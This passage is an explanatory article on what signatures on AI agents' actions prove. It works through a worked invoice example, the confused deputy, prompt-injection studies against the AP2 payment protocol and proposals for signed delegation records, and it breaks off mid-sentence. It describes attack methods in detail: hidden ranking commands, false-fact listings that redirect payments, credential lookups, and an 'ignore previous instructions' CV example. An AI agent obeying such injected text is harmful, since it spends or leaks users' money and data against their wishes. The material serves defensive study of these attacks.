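# Signed actions of AI agents and the source of the instructions behind them

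## What does a signature on an agent's action prove?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send an email, edit a file or move money. Some agents sign their actions with a digital signature, a value that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number called the private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A bank that receives a signed payment order from an agent can therefore tell which key was used to sign it. The bank cannot tell from the signature whether the customer asked for the payment or the agent made it because of a sentence in a stranger's email.

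*HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording how a person delegates authority to an agent, cites a 2025 survey, the AI Agent Index, in which only one of 30 deployed systems (ChatGPT Agent) signed its requests. Banks have still encountered the underlying problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference that discussed the case of a bank that knows what a shopping agent spent but doesn't know what the shopper allowed.

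### How a signature scheme works

A signature scheme begins with key generation, in which an algorithm picks a private key at random and derives a public key from it. The owner keeps the private key secret and may publish the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software usually runs it through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. To verify the signature, the recipient's software computes the digest again, tests it against the signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects the signature.

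NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which binds US federal agencies, approves three techniques, and RSA is the easiest of them to follow on paper. The key owner chooses two secret primes p and q, multiplies them to get N, and finds numbers e and d such that e·d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). The pair (N, e) is the public key and d is the private key. For a message with digest h, the signature is

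s = h^d mod N

and the verifier accepts if s^e mod N equals h. Take p = 3 and q = 11, so that N = 33; then e = 3 and d = 7 will do, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves 1 on division by 20. A digest of 4 gives the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The verifier computes 16^3 = 4096, which leaves 4 on division by 33, and accepts. If someone alters the message on the way and its digest becomes 5, the verifier still gets 4 out of the signature and rejects. NIST requires an N of at least 2,048 bits, and real implementations also pad the digest before they sign it. The hash function has to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest, because a signature on one would also fit the other.

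The property that makes all this useful is unforgeability, and its exact definition matters for agents. The attacker knows the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages the attacker likes; call the set of those messages Q. The attacker wins by producing a message m\* outside Q together with a signature s\* that verifies. A scheme is unforgeable if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

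Pr[ Verify(public key, m\*, s\*) = accept and m\* ∉ Q ] is negligible.

The definition of unforgeability assumes that an attacker can get genuine signatures on messages of the attacker's choosing. Those messages make up the set Q, and a signature on any of them does not count as a forgery. A scheme can therefore be perfectly unforgeable and offer no protection against someone who gets the signer to sign.

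### What a valid signature establishes

A successful signature check shows that someone or something applied the private key belonging to a given public key to the exact bytes that were checked. NIST calls this calculation verification. Validation also requires assurance of the signer's identity, that the public key is sound, and that the signer possessed the private key at the time of signing. NIST notes that without a link between the key and an identity, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. That link is usually a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that ties a public key to its owner. A valid signature also doesn't show that a message is being submitted for the first time. Someone who records a signed transfer order can submit it again, and the signature will verify again. The bank can prevent a repeat transfer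 by numbering its orders and refusing duplicates.

Even with a sound certificate and numbered orders, the verifier does not know who controlled the key. In *Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) describe a signer, Alice, whose signature proves only that her private key was used, because her computer lies between her and the key. Malicious code on that computer could sign without her knowledge. Even if Alice had to approve each signature with a fingerprint, the code could wait for her approval and then substitute its own message while her screen still showed the one she meant to sign.

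The verifier also can't tell from a digital signature what the signer understood. *The limits of crypto and authentication*, a 2005 mailing list post, says that a handwritten signature normally implies that a person has read, understood and agreed to something, while a digital signature is evidence only of having the key.

A signature doesn't record why the agent signed. Verification uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so it cannot distinguish between two signings of the same message for different reasons. Under EdDSA, a NIST-approved scheme, the signer needs no fresh random number for each message, so the two signatures would be identical. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), whose examples include an agent approving an invoice, adds that signatures and logs don't prove in advance that an action will be correct or compliant.

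### Non-repudiation in cryptography and in law

Engineers describe the value of signatures as evidence with the term non-repudiation, which in its technical sense means that a signer cannot credibly deny having made a signature. Ellison and Schneier explain it by comparison with an older technique, the message authentication code, for which Alice and Bob share a single secret key. If Bob shows a judge an order to pay him a million dollars with a correct code from Alice, the judge learns little, since Bob could have computed the code himself. If Alice uses a digital signature instead, Bob and the judge can check it but cannot produce it. NIST similarly defines non-repudiation as a third party's ability to verify that data came from a specific entity in possession of the private key.

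Lawyers and technologists use the term "non-repudiation" differently. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) points out that in law a person can always repudiate a signature. They may claim that it was forged, or that it is genuine but was obtained by fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct (roughly, taking unfair advantage of a weaker party). Checking the signature cannot settle the second kind of claim. McCullagh and Caelli were mainly concerned with the burden of proof. The party relying on a paper signature has to show that it is genuine. They argued that the technical usage either moves that burden to the owner of the key or takes away the owner's right to dispute the signature. They read Article 13 of a United Nations model law on electronic commerce as shifting the burden in this way, and Australia chose not to copy that provision in its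 1999 statute.

Slaw's *the myth of non repudiation* (2012) found that engineers and the marketing staff of e-signature vendors still had the habit twelve years later. Some system designers had even given non-repudiation its own bit in the coding of a signature. McCullagh and Caelli had already doubted that one bit in a certificate could settle whether a person signed.

They had in mind a compromised computer. A virus finds the file with the private key, sends it to a thief and deletes itself. Afterwards, neither the key's owner nor the relying party can prove who made a signature, so shifting the burden of proof only changes which of them loses. They proposed a trusted signing system, whose source code evaluators have examined to check that it signs only what its user intends. With such a system, the burden could fairly stay with the relying party, as it does for signatures on paper.

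Even with this remedy, an agent may sign a payment its user never wanted because of something it has read. This can happen when the key is in tamper-resistant hardware, the computer is free of malicious code, and the signing software follows its specification exactly. The nearest of the old legal grounds is probably a genuine signature obtained by fraud, although here the deception works on software, and the person bound by the signature may not know about it until the money has gone.

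In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) restate the two senses of non-repudiation for AI agents. Key-holder non-repudiation, proof that the holder of a key produced a signature, is reliably achievable. They call intent non-repudiation, proof that a human understood and intended the particular effect, an open problem because a probabilistic model turns the task a person approved into a specific action, and that step leaves no cryptographic record. The review also cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments.

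A fuller log helps with part of this. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" as a property of the whole record. For every action of a designated kind, the log must bind together the agent's identity, its inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the sequence, so that no one, including the operator, can later deny or alter any of these undetected. Such a log would preserve a stranger's email among the inputs, but the definition does not require the log to show which input caused the action.

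### How an agent arrives at a signed action

An agent's model works on a single body of text, its context. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this context grows. It starts with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and sets rules, followed by the user's request. The agent program sends this text to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run an action, with a name and arguments, such as pay(account, amount). The program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, repeating these steps until the model treats the task as complete. If the agent signs its tool calls, the signature covers the finished call but not the context from which the model produced it. The title of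 *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against the payment protocol AP2, refers to this gap.

Much of what the tools bring back is untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have created. Prompt injection is untrusted content that makes an agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is possible because language models enforce no boundary between commands and data. A database can keep the two apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a form ever runs as a command, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the reader to ignore previous instructions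 and approve the candidate, a model that screens CVs may act on it.

Choi and colleagues put this into a formula. Write I for the instructions, D_T for trusted data such as the sender's address that an email service supplies, and D_U for untrusted data such as the body of the email. An attacker adds some text D_A to the untrusted part. Instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U)),

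that is, when the model responds to the attacker's text much as it would if the text stood among its instructions. In what they call agent data injection, the right-hand side becomes LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U)). The model keeps to the user's task and treats the attacker's text as reliable data.

The source of an instruction can also become unclear even when the context contains no hidden command. Long-running agents replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. Some systems use the user's own words to decide what an agent may do, and *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) identifies a failure in which such a system treats the summary as the user's own words, although it is another program's account of them.

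### Ana's invoice

Suppose Ana receives an email from her plumber with an invoice for 480 euros, payable to account P. She tells her agent to pay it. The agent can read her inbox, and it signs payment orders with a key that her bank recognises. If nothing goes wrong, the agent finds the invoice, then issues and signs the order pay(P, 480).

In case A, the inbox also contains an email in which a stranger tells the agent to make a second payment of 480 euros, to account X. The agent pays the plumber and then issues pay(X, 480).

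In case B, the stranger's email falsely states that the plumber's bank account has changed to X, but it contains no command. The agent issues a single order, pay(X, 480), and the plumber gets nothing.

Both transfers to X carry valid signatures. The signed bytes are the same in the two cases, except for reference numbers and times. They would also be the same if Ana had asked the agent to send 480 euros to a friend who owned account X.

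The literature separates the two kinds of attack, though not always under the same names. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists malicious instructions under indirect prompt injection and malicious data separately. Case B resembles agent data injection, but Choi and colleagues' attacker disguises text as something the tool supplied, such as the sender field of an email, while the stranger in Ana's case lies in the body of a message. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an example of the plain lie, in which an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether that email is deceptive depends on whether the approval took place. By the definition above, cases A and B are both prompt injection, since in each a stranger's text changed what the agent did against Ana's wishes.

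### Signer, authoriser and instruction source

When Alice signs a contract with a pen, she holds the pen, has the authority to sign and has decided to sign. Surapani and colleagues observe that with an agent, the component that chooses an action, the user who requested the task and the runtime that holds the credentials may all be different entities. It helps to distinguish three roles in a signed action. The signer holds the key and is usually the agent or its provider. The authoriser is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. The instruction source is whoever wrote the text that led the agent to choose the action.

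| Transfer | Signer | Authoriser | Instruction source | Origin of the account number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest invoice, pay(P, 480) | Ana's agent | Ana | Ana | Plumber's email |
| Case A, second payment, pay(X, 480) | Ana's agent | Ana | Stranger | Stranger's email |
| Case B, pay(X, 480) | Ana's agent | Ana | Ana for the payment, stranger for the account | Stranger's email |

By itself, the signature bears only on the first role. It may support an inference about the authoriser if the bank has a record that Ana gave this agent power over her account. It gives no information about the instruction source, the only role that differs between case A and an order from Ana herself. Case B does not fit in a single cell, because Ana asked for a payment and the stranger supplied one of its arguments.

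A signature can be supplemented with a record of where data came from, which can track two different things. Provenance of bytes records where a piece of data was copied from, while provenance of influence records everything that could have affected a choice, whether or not its words were copied. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a tool call whose name, repo.write_file, is copied exactly from a trusted list of tools, while the decision to call that tool came from text an attacker could write. Something similar would happen to Ana if the stranger's command in case A were to pay last month's supplier again. The agent would take the account number from Ana's saved payees, so every byte of the order would come from a trusted source even though the stranger had prompted the payment.

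Santos-Grueiro therefore keeps one set of influences for each sensitive field of a call and another for the event of making the call. In case A, the stranger's email belongs in the set for the event, because the second payment would not have happened without it. In case B, the payment would have happened anyway, but the email caused harm by influencing the account field, so it belongs in that field's set. These sets have to err on the side of inclusion. A model that has read forty emails in one context could have drawn on any of them, so a cautious record may list all forty, including those that made no difference.

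An outsider also appears in the record of the honest payment. Ana never typed the plumber's account number. Her agent took it from an email, which is untrusted content in the same sense as the stranger's message. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) allows for this with two tests. Source authorisation fails when any text that functioned as an instruction came from a source outside an authenticated set, as when a recipe page tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use. Action alignment separates legitimate instructions from malicious ones. The framework counts a case as indirect prompt injection only when both tests fail. If the invoice counts as an instruction to pay account P, it fails the source test but passes the alignment test, because Ana wanted to pay the plumber at P. The false notice in case B fails both, but only someone who knows the plumber's real account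 can tell. A bank or an agent that refused every payment influenced by an outsider would stop the stranger but also leave the plumber unpaid. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attribute this drawback to any defence that cuts an agent off from external content, because it blocks true claims along with false ones.

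## How does untrusted text come to steer a validly signed action?

Ana's agent had a signing key and access to her bank account. The stranger had neither, but could make the agent use both on their behalf just by emailing it. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, and the problem is much older than language models.

### The confused deputy

In the late 1970s, a company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing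 file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious fixes. Customers had good reasons to write files outside their own directories, so the compiler could not refuse to do it. A ban on SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers granted the licence. Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the company, and its lack of any way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it.

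Ana's agent is the same kind of deputy. It holds her authority over the account and takes the account number from whatever it has read. At Tymshare, though, the misleading input was a file name typed where the compiler expected one. An engineer could have listed every point at which a customer's text affected which file the compiler opened. Nobody can make such a list for an agent, because any sentence in any email or product page may affect any tool call.

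The person at fault is usually different too. At Tymshare, the person running the program misused it, whereas an agent's user may be honest and never see the text that misdirects it. An opinion piece from O'Reilly describes such a case, ForcedLeak, which researchers at Noma disclosed in September 2025. The attacker put instructions in the description field of a public sales enquiry form. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to process the enquiry. The agent did so, but also sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. An authorised program had sent data to an approved address, so it broke no access rule.

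### A purchase under AP2

Payments are a good place to study the problem because a payment protocol for agents already uses signatures for each purchase. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to let agents make purchases that merchants and banks can check. The first version of AP2 defines three records, called mandates.

| Mandate | What it records | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the user wants, as the agent understood it, with an expiry time | The user, if the agent is to buy in the user's absence |
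| Cart | The exact goods, price and delivery address | The merchant, then the user |
| Payment | The amount and payment method, whether an agent took part and whether the user was present | The user, through a trusted device |

Suppose Ana wants running shoes and stays at her screen. Her shopping agent restates the request as an intent mandate, and she confirms it. The agent passes the request to merchants and looks through the products they offer. The chosen merchant draws up a cart and signs it, which commits the merchant to deliver those goods at that price. The agent shows Ana the cart, and she picks a card. Her device then displays the purchase on a screen the agent does not control, and when she confirms, the device signs an approval. The merchant's payment processor checks the approval before taking the money.

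AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* rearranges this into two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Each has a closed form, which covers one specific purchase, and an open form, which limits what the agent may choose. If Ana is present, the trusted screen signs both closed mandates with her key. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, if she will be away, she signs the open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the closed mandates with its own private key. (In a variant, the company that provides the agent signs in place of the user.) So the agent signs only when Ana is away, but it also selects the purchase that is signed with her key when she is present.

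In both versions, the agent reads the merchant's product names and descriptions before the cart exists, then decides what to recommend. No signature covers that decision. The merchant's signature on the cart protects it against later changes by anyone else, but it doesn't help if the merchant wrote a misleading description, because the merchant will willingly sign the resulting cart.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. To contain the damage if an injected agent picks a bad product, the protocol relies on the merchant's signature and whatever limits the user has signed.

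### Attacks through a merchant's product text

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, were apparently the first to publish prompt-injection attacks on AP2. They built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it search for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each condition. With clean listings, it never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid a ranking instruction in one product's description, the agent put that product first in all ten trials. In six of those trials, the ranking plainly contradicted the user's request. In a separate attack, a malicious user persuaded the agent to reveal other customers' data in two of ten trials.

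These were small tests of a single shopping task, and a product ranked first is not necessarily bought. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, published by Yedidel Louck, Amit Dvir and Ariel Stulman in 2026, followed the attacks further into the protocol. The researchers ran the AP2 reference deployment, a working example that the protocol's maintainers publish for developers, without changing its source code. The user is honest, and the attacker is a merchant who controls the text of their own listings but not the user's request, the wallet, the model or the agent's system prompt. The payment details belonged to 51 fictional users. The sample agent they tested, which handles purchases with the user present, sets no spending limits.

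The attacks fall into three families. Vault Whisper targets payment credentials. The agent normally sends the user's email address to the wallet and gets back a list of cards the user can pay with. In the attack, the merchant's description contains an instruction to look up a second person's email address as well. If the agent complies, a reference to that person's card enters its context. This closely resembles Hardy's compiler, because an outsider chooses the name, the agent supplies it, and the wallet returns the card reference because the agent has access. The lookup happens before a cart exists, so no mandate covers it.

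The Branded Whisper attack targets the cart. The description contains instructions for the agent to favour the attacker's product, push down a competitor, add an item nobody requested, raise a price or send the payment to a different merchant. An attempt counted as a success only if the corruption appeared in the signed cart.

In Selection Whisper, the merchant makes a false claim about the goods, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent then recommends the more expensive product, though the claim contains no instructions. The cart lists a real item at its advertised price, and every signature on it is genuine.

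| Attack | What the merchant's text alters | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The credential lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (78.6 to 95.7) |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42.3 to 68.8) |
| Selection Whisper | The choice of product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63.4 to 81.4) |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks. The Selection Whisper figure comes from a newer model than the other two, and the same attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Selection Whisper figure also measures what the agent recommended, while the Branded Whisper figure measures what ended up in the cart.

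The wording also matters a great deal. The researchers refined their text over three rounds, keeping the model and the scoring fixed. Vault Whisper rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper from 14% to 34% to 56%. A merchant who guesses at a wording should probably expect a result near the first figure, while one who tests wordings on a copy of the agent can expect a result nearer the last. Such testing is cheap, as the researchers ran 1,440 scenarios on eight models for $7.35.

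Google accepted the credential leak as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. When the paper came out, the attack still worked on the current reference deployment, and the false-fact attacks were under separate review.

The choice of model makes a large difference, but a buyer could not easily predict it. Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. The larger models were no safer, with 67.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The researchers first recorded zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro because a limit on reply length cut off its answers before they reached the product's name.) Selection Whisper succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

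The Vault Whisper comparison covered eight models from seven organisations, with a more general prompt and twenty trials per model. Mistral Large 3 leaked the other person's card every time, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 never did. One Google model leaked it in 95% of trials and another in 5%. Two models with the same price per token leaked it in 95% and 85% of trials.

AP2 itself isn't the cause. The researchers planted a Selection Whisper sentence in two unrelated systems for shopping agents, uAgents and CoralOS. The agent switched to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS, compared with 0 of 30 on each system without the sentence. The common feature is an agent that reads text from sellers and chooses for a buyer.

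A reference deployment is a sample for developers, and a finished product might have better protection. So the researchers also tested Google's own consumer assistant. They pasted their strongest sentence into the chat, and in eight trials out of eight the assistant rejected it and recommended the cheaper product. Then they put the sentence on an ordinary web page and had the assistant fetch the page. They tried four wordings, with twelve trials each:

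- a claim about the cheaper product's stock position worked 7 times
- a claim that it was too small for the job worked 11 times
- a claim that the dearer product matched or beat it on every requested specification worked 12 times
- a claim that the catalogue had retired it in favour of the dearer one worked 12 times

A control page with the same two products and no added claim never changed the recommendation. Louck and colleagues conclude that the assistant filters what the user types but not what it retrieves. A shopping agent most needs to filter what it retrieves, because a dishonest merchant's text will arrive on a fetched page.

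Each condition had only 8 to 13 trials, and the researchers advise against reading the percentages as precise, but the contrast between 0 of 12 and 12 of 12 is too large to be chance. On the assistant's premium setting, the strongest wording succeeded in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the two trials where the attack failed, the model wrote that the page looked like a test of its resistance to prompt injection, so it could evidently recognise the attack, though it seldom did.

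### Why a false fact works where a command fails

A command to an agent doesn't belong in a product description. If a shoe listing contains an instruction to query someone's wallet, a model can learn to ignore it without knowing anything about the product, and developers now train models to do this.

A statement about stock, on the other hand, is normal in a listing, and an agent cannot shop without believing most of what merchants write about their goods. A false notice that a product has been discontinued may be word for word the same as a true one. No filter that reads only the text can tell them apart, because the difference is whether the merchant still stocks the product. The same is true of the false notice about the plumber's account in case B.

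Louck and colleagues compared explicit instructions with false claims as ways to promote a product. Recent Claude Opus models obeyed an explicit instruction in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios. When the text instead falsely presented the product as the in-stock successor to another, 27 models from six organisations acted on the claim in 71.8% of trials overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 32 of its trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (about 8%) and acted on the false claim in 9 of 32 (about 28%).

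This comparison is only suggestive. The instructions and the claims appeared in different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap, and with only 32 trials the true rate for Sonnet 4.6 could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. Commands also still work. Two of xAI's Grok models obeyed the explicit instruction more than half the time, and the Vault Whisper text, which reached 90%, is a command. The results do support the conclusion that a model's resistance to commands is a poor guide to its resistance to lies.

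Some of the false claims concerned the transaction itself: that the price was higher than the listing showed, that an extra item could not be removed, or that payment should go to a different recipient. Nearly every model produced a cart that reflected these claims. The researchers ran 24 scenarios with a false recipient on the 27 models and counted 634 successful redirections. Redirecting a payment this way is Ana's case B in a shop. Unlike a Selection Whisper cart, a cart with the wrong recipient differs visibly from the listing, and the researchers' proposed defence, A-VIP, checks for such differences.

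Claude Opus 5 shows that a model can resist. It treated the claim as something to verify, and in its replies it declined to recommend an unfamiliar expensive brand, offered to check availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. This works less well than the 1.2% may suggest, because the merchant it would ask about availability is the one who told the lie. A model that discounts every such claim will also sometimes steer its user towards a product that really is out of stock.

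A human shopper could fall for the same sentence, and the merchant would then be guilty of ordinary deception. This is a reason to doubt that better models alone will remove the problem. But a shopper who reads the listing at least knows that the merchant made the claim, while a user who sees only the agent's recommendation may take it for the agent's own judgement.

### How often current models follow injected text

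Researchers have measured prompt injection more widely in general office work than in payments. One common benchmark is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools such as an email account and a bank account. Each security test pairs a task from the user, such as paying a bill, with a goal of the attacker, such as sending money elsewhere. The benchmark places the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the user's task. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

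Both results are necessary because an agent could be perfectly secure by refusing every task. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) used AgentDojo to show that agents under its defence completed more of the users' tasks than agents under earlier defences. The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom have also used the benchmark. AgentDojo has no signed chain of mandates, which is one reason Louck and colleagues built a separate set of 1,544 scenarios for AP2.

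Testing a model against a fixed set of attack texts tends to overstate its resistance, because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Adaptive tests let the attacker revise the text over many attempts. Anthropic reports results from such tests in the system cards it publishes with new models. VentureBeat summarised those for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

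The growth from 17.8% to 78.6% shows how persistence pays, and also where it stops paying. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)^200,

which is indistinguishable from 100%. The measured figure is well short of that, so the attempts were not alike. Some of the test cases gave way early, and others held out against everything the attacker tried.

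Newer models resist prompt injection better. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

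The 0.41% figure is more reassuring if it is the share of scenarios in which the attacker got through at least once in 200 attempts, because then only about one scenario in 240 was vulnerable. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9959^200, or about 56%. The real probability would probably be lower, because independence is a poor assumption, as the Opus 4.6 figures show.

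A low attack success rate in coding also does not carry over to other work. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in its coding test, but most of the graphical test cases had a successful attack by the 200th attempt. The closest measurements for shopping agents, which read pages written to sell them something, come from Louck and colleagues. In their tests, Selection Whisper succeeded between 1.2% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the model, and Vault Whisper ranged from no leaks to a leak in every trial.

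## Does it help to sign the instructions as well?

Ana's bank can verify that her agent signed an order. It would know more if it could also verify what Ana told the agent to do. AP2's mandates provide some of this evidence for purchases, and several designers have proposed signed records of users' requests to agents in general.

### Delegation tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic scheme, which builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These protocols let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. In the scheme, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two. The delegation token is a signed record that the user has given the agent authority of a stated scope and duration. The paper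 also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that a computer can enforce.

*HDP*, by Asiri Dalugoda of the company Helixar, adds a history of the agents that handled the task. (The letters stand for Human Delegation Provenance.) Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay the plumber, and the assistant passes the job to a separate payment agent. Her token might look like this:

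| Part of the token | What it holds | Ana's token |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Token number, times of issue and expiry (24 hours apart by default), session number | Expires tomorrow at noon, session 71 |
| Principal | An identifier for the person giving the authority | Ana's email address |
| Scope | The person's intent in free text, the permitted tools, the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent may use the network or store data, the maximum number of hops | "Pay the plumber's invoice"; read_email and pay; confidential; network yes, storage no; five hops |
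| Chain | One entry, called a hop, for each step of delegation, with the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of the action | Assistant: "found invoice, passing it on". Payment agent: "paying 480 euros" |
| Signature | The root signature, which covers the header, principal and scope | Added when Ana starts the task |

Each hop also has a signature. For hop n, the software signs the list

[root signature, hop 1, …, hop n − 1, hop n],

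in which the earlier hops appear with their own signatures. If someone edits the assistant's entry, its signature no longer verifies, and neither does any later one. A recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, their signatures, their number and the session. This takes only the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time, so the recipient can do it offline. Dalugoda puts the time for ten hops at under two milliseconds.

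In the current version, the issuer makes every signature in the token with its own key. The issuer might be Ana's employer or the company that provides the agent, and Ana may appear only as an identifier in a field. A hop signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, but not that the payment agent produced it. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

HDP can reveal a prompt injection in two situations. An agent may act without a token, which leaves no record of delegation, or an attacker may invent a hop but be unable to sign it. Neither happens in case A. Ana's agent holds a genuine token when it reads the stranger's email, the token permits the pay tool, and the agent adds a genuine hop for the second payment. *HDP* acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect a genuine hop whose summary misrepresents the action. The protocol also leaves other software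 to judge whether an action fits the stated intent.

### A receipt signed by the user

An agent's operator, the company that builds and runs it, also gives it instructions, which Ana may never see. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) deals mainly with an operator that gets a user's consent to one thing and tells the agent to do another. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols. Such drafts expire after six months at most, and this version, from May 2026, expired on 22 November.

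The operator first shows Ana the agent's instructions and proposed limits. Ana, not an issuer, signs these with her own private key. The signed receipt then goes to an append-only log, where each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so inserting or deleting an entry leaves a detectable break. The agent may start only after the log returns a timestamp and a proof that it has recorded the receipt.

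The receipt lists the actions Ana allows and denies, each as an operation and a resource. It also contains prohibitions that the operator cannot override, a start and end time, a hash of the operator's instructions, and Ana's public key and signature. Nelson forbids natural language in the scope, whereas HDP records the user's intent in free text. A computer can therefore decide whether an action is within Nelson's scope, but the scope cannot contain a phrase like "the plumber's invoice". Ana could allow any payment from her current account, or only payments to account P. If she names P, the agent cannot pay X in case A or case B. But then she has to find the plumber's account number herself, which was part of the job she wanted to hand over.

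Before each action, the verifying software hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. If the operator later tells the agent to route payments through a partner that charges a fee, the hash changes and the agent has to stop. The stranger's email doesn't change the hash, because it isn't part of the operator's instructions, and neither is Ana's own request. The receipt can also include a hash of the model's name, version and settings, so the software can detect whether the operator has swapped the model. But the model Ana agreed to can still follow the stranger's instructions.

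One optional check concerns the source of the instruction. The receipt may list trusted sources, such as the user and the system prompt, and each action may carry a label for the source of the instruction behind it. The software refuses the action if the labelled source is not on the list. Nelson describes this as the primary defence against prompt injection. But an action with no label passes the check. To label the second payment correctly, something has to work out that the instruction came from the stranger's email and not from Ana, and the model that confused the two is poorly suited to doing this.

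Nelson also requires a log of refused actions, on the grounds that an injected agent will tend to try things outside its scope. The log could expose a clumsy attacker, but in case A the agent stays within its scope if Ana has allowed payments in general.

### Signed prompts and hash-chained context

Delegation tokens and receipts set limits at the start of a task. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signatures to the steps in between. To pay the plumber, an agent may write prompts of its own, such as "find the plumber's latest invoice". In their system, each prompt is a signed object

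P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ),

where σ is a signature over the other fields. A derived prompt also contains the text and signature of the prompt it came from and of the root prompt, which is the user's original request.

The policy has three parts: allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints C, such as a spending limit. When the agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. For two policies, the rule is

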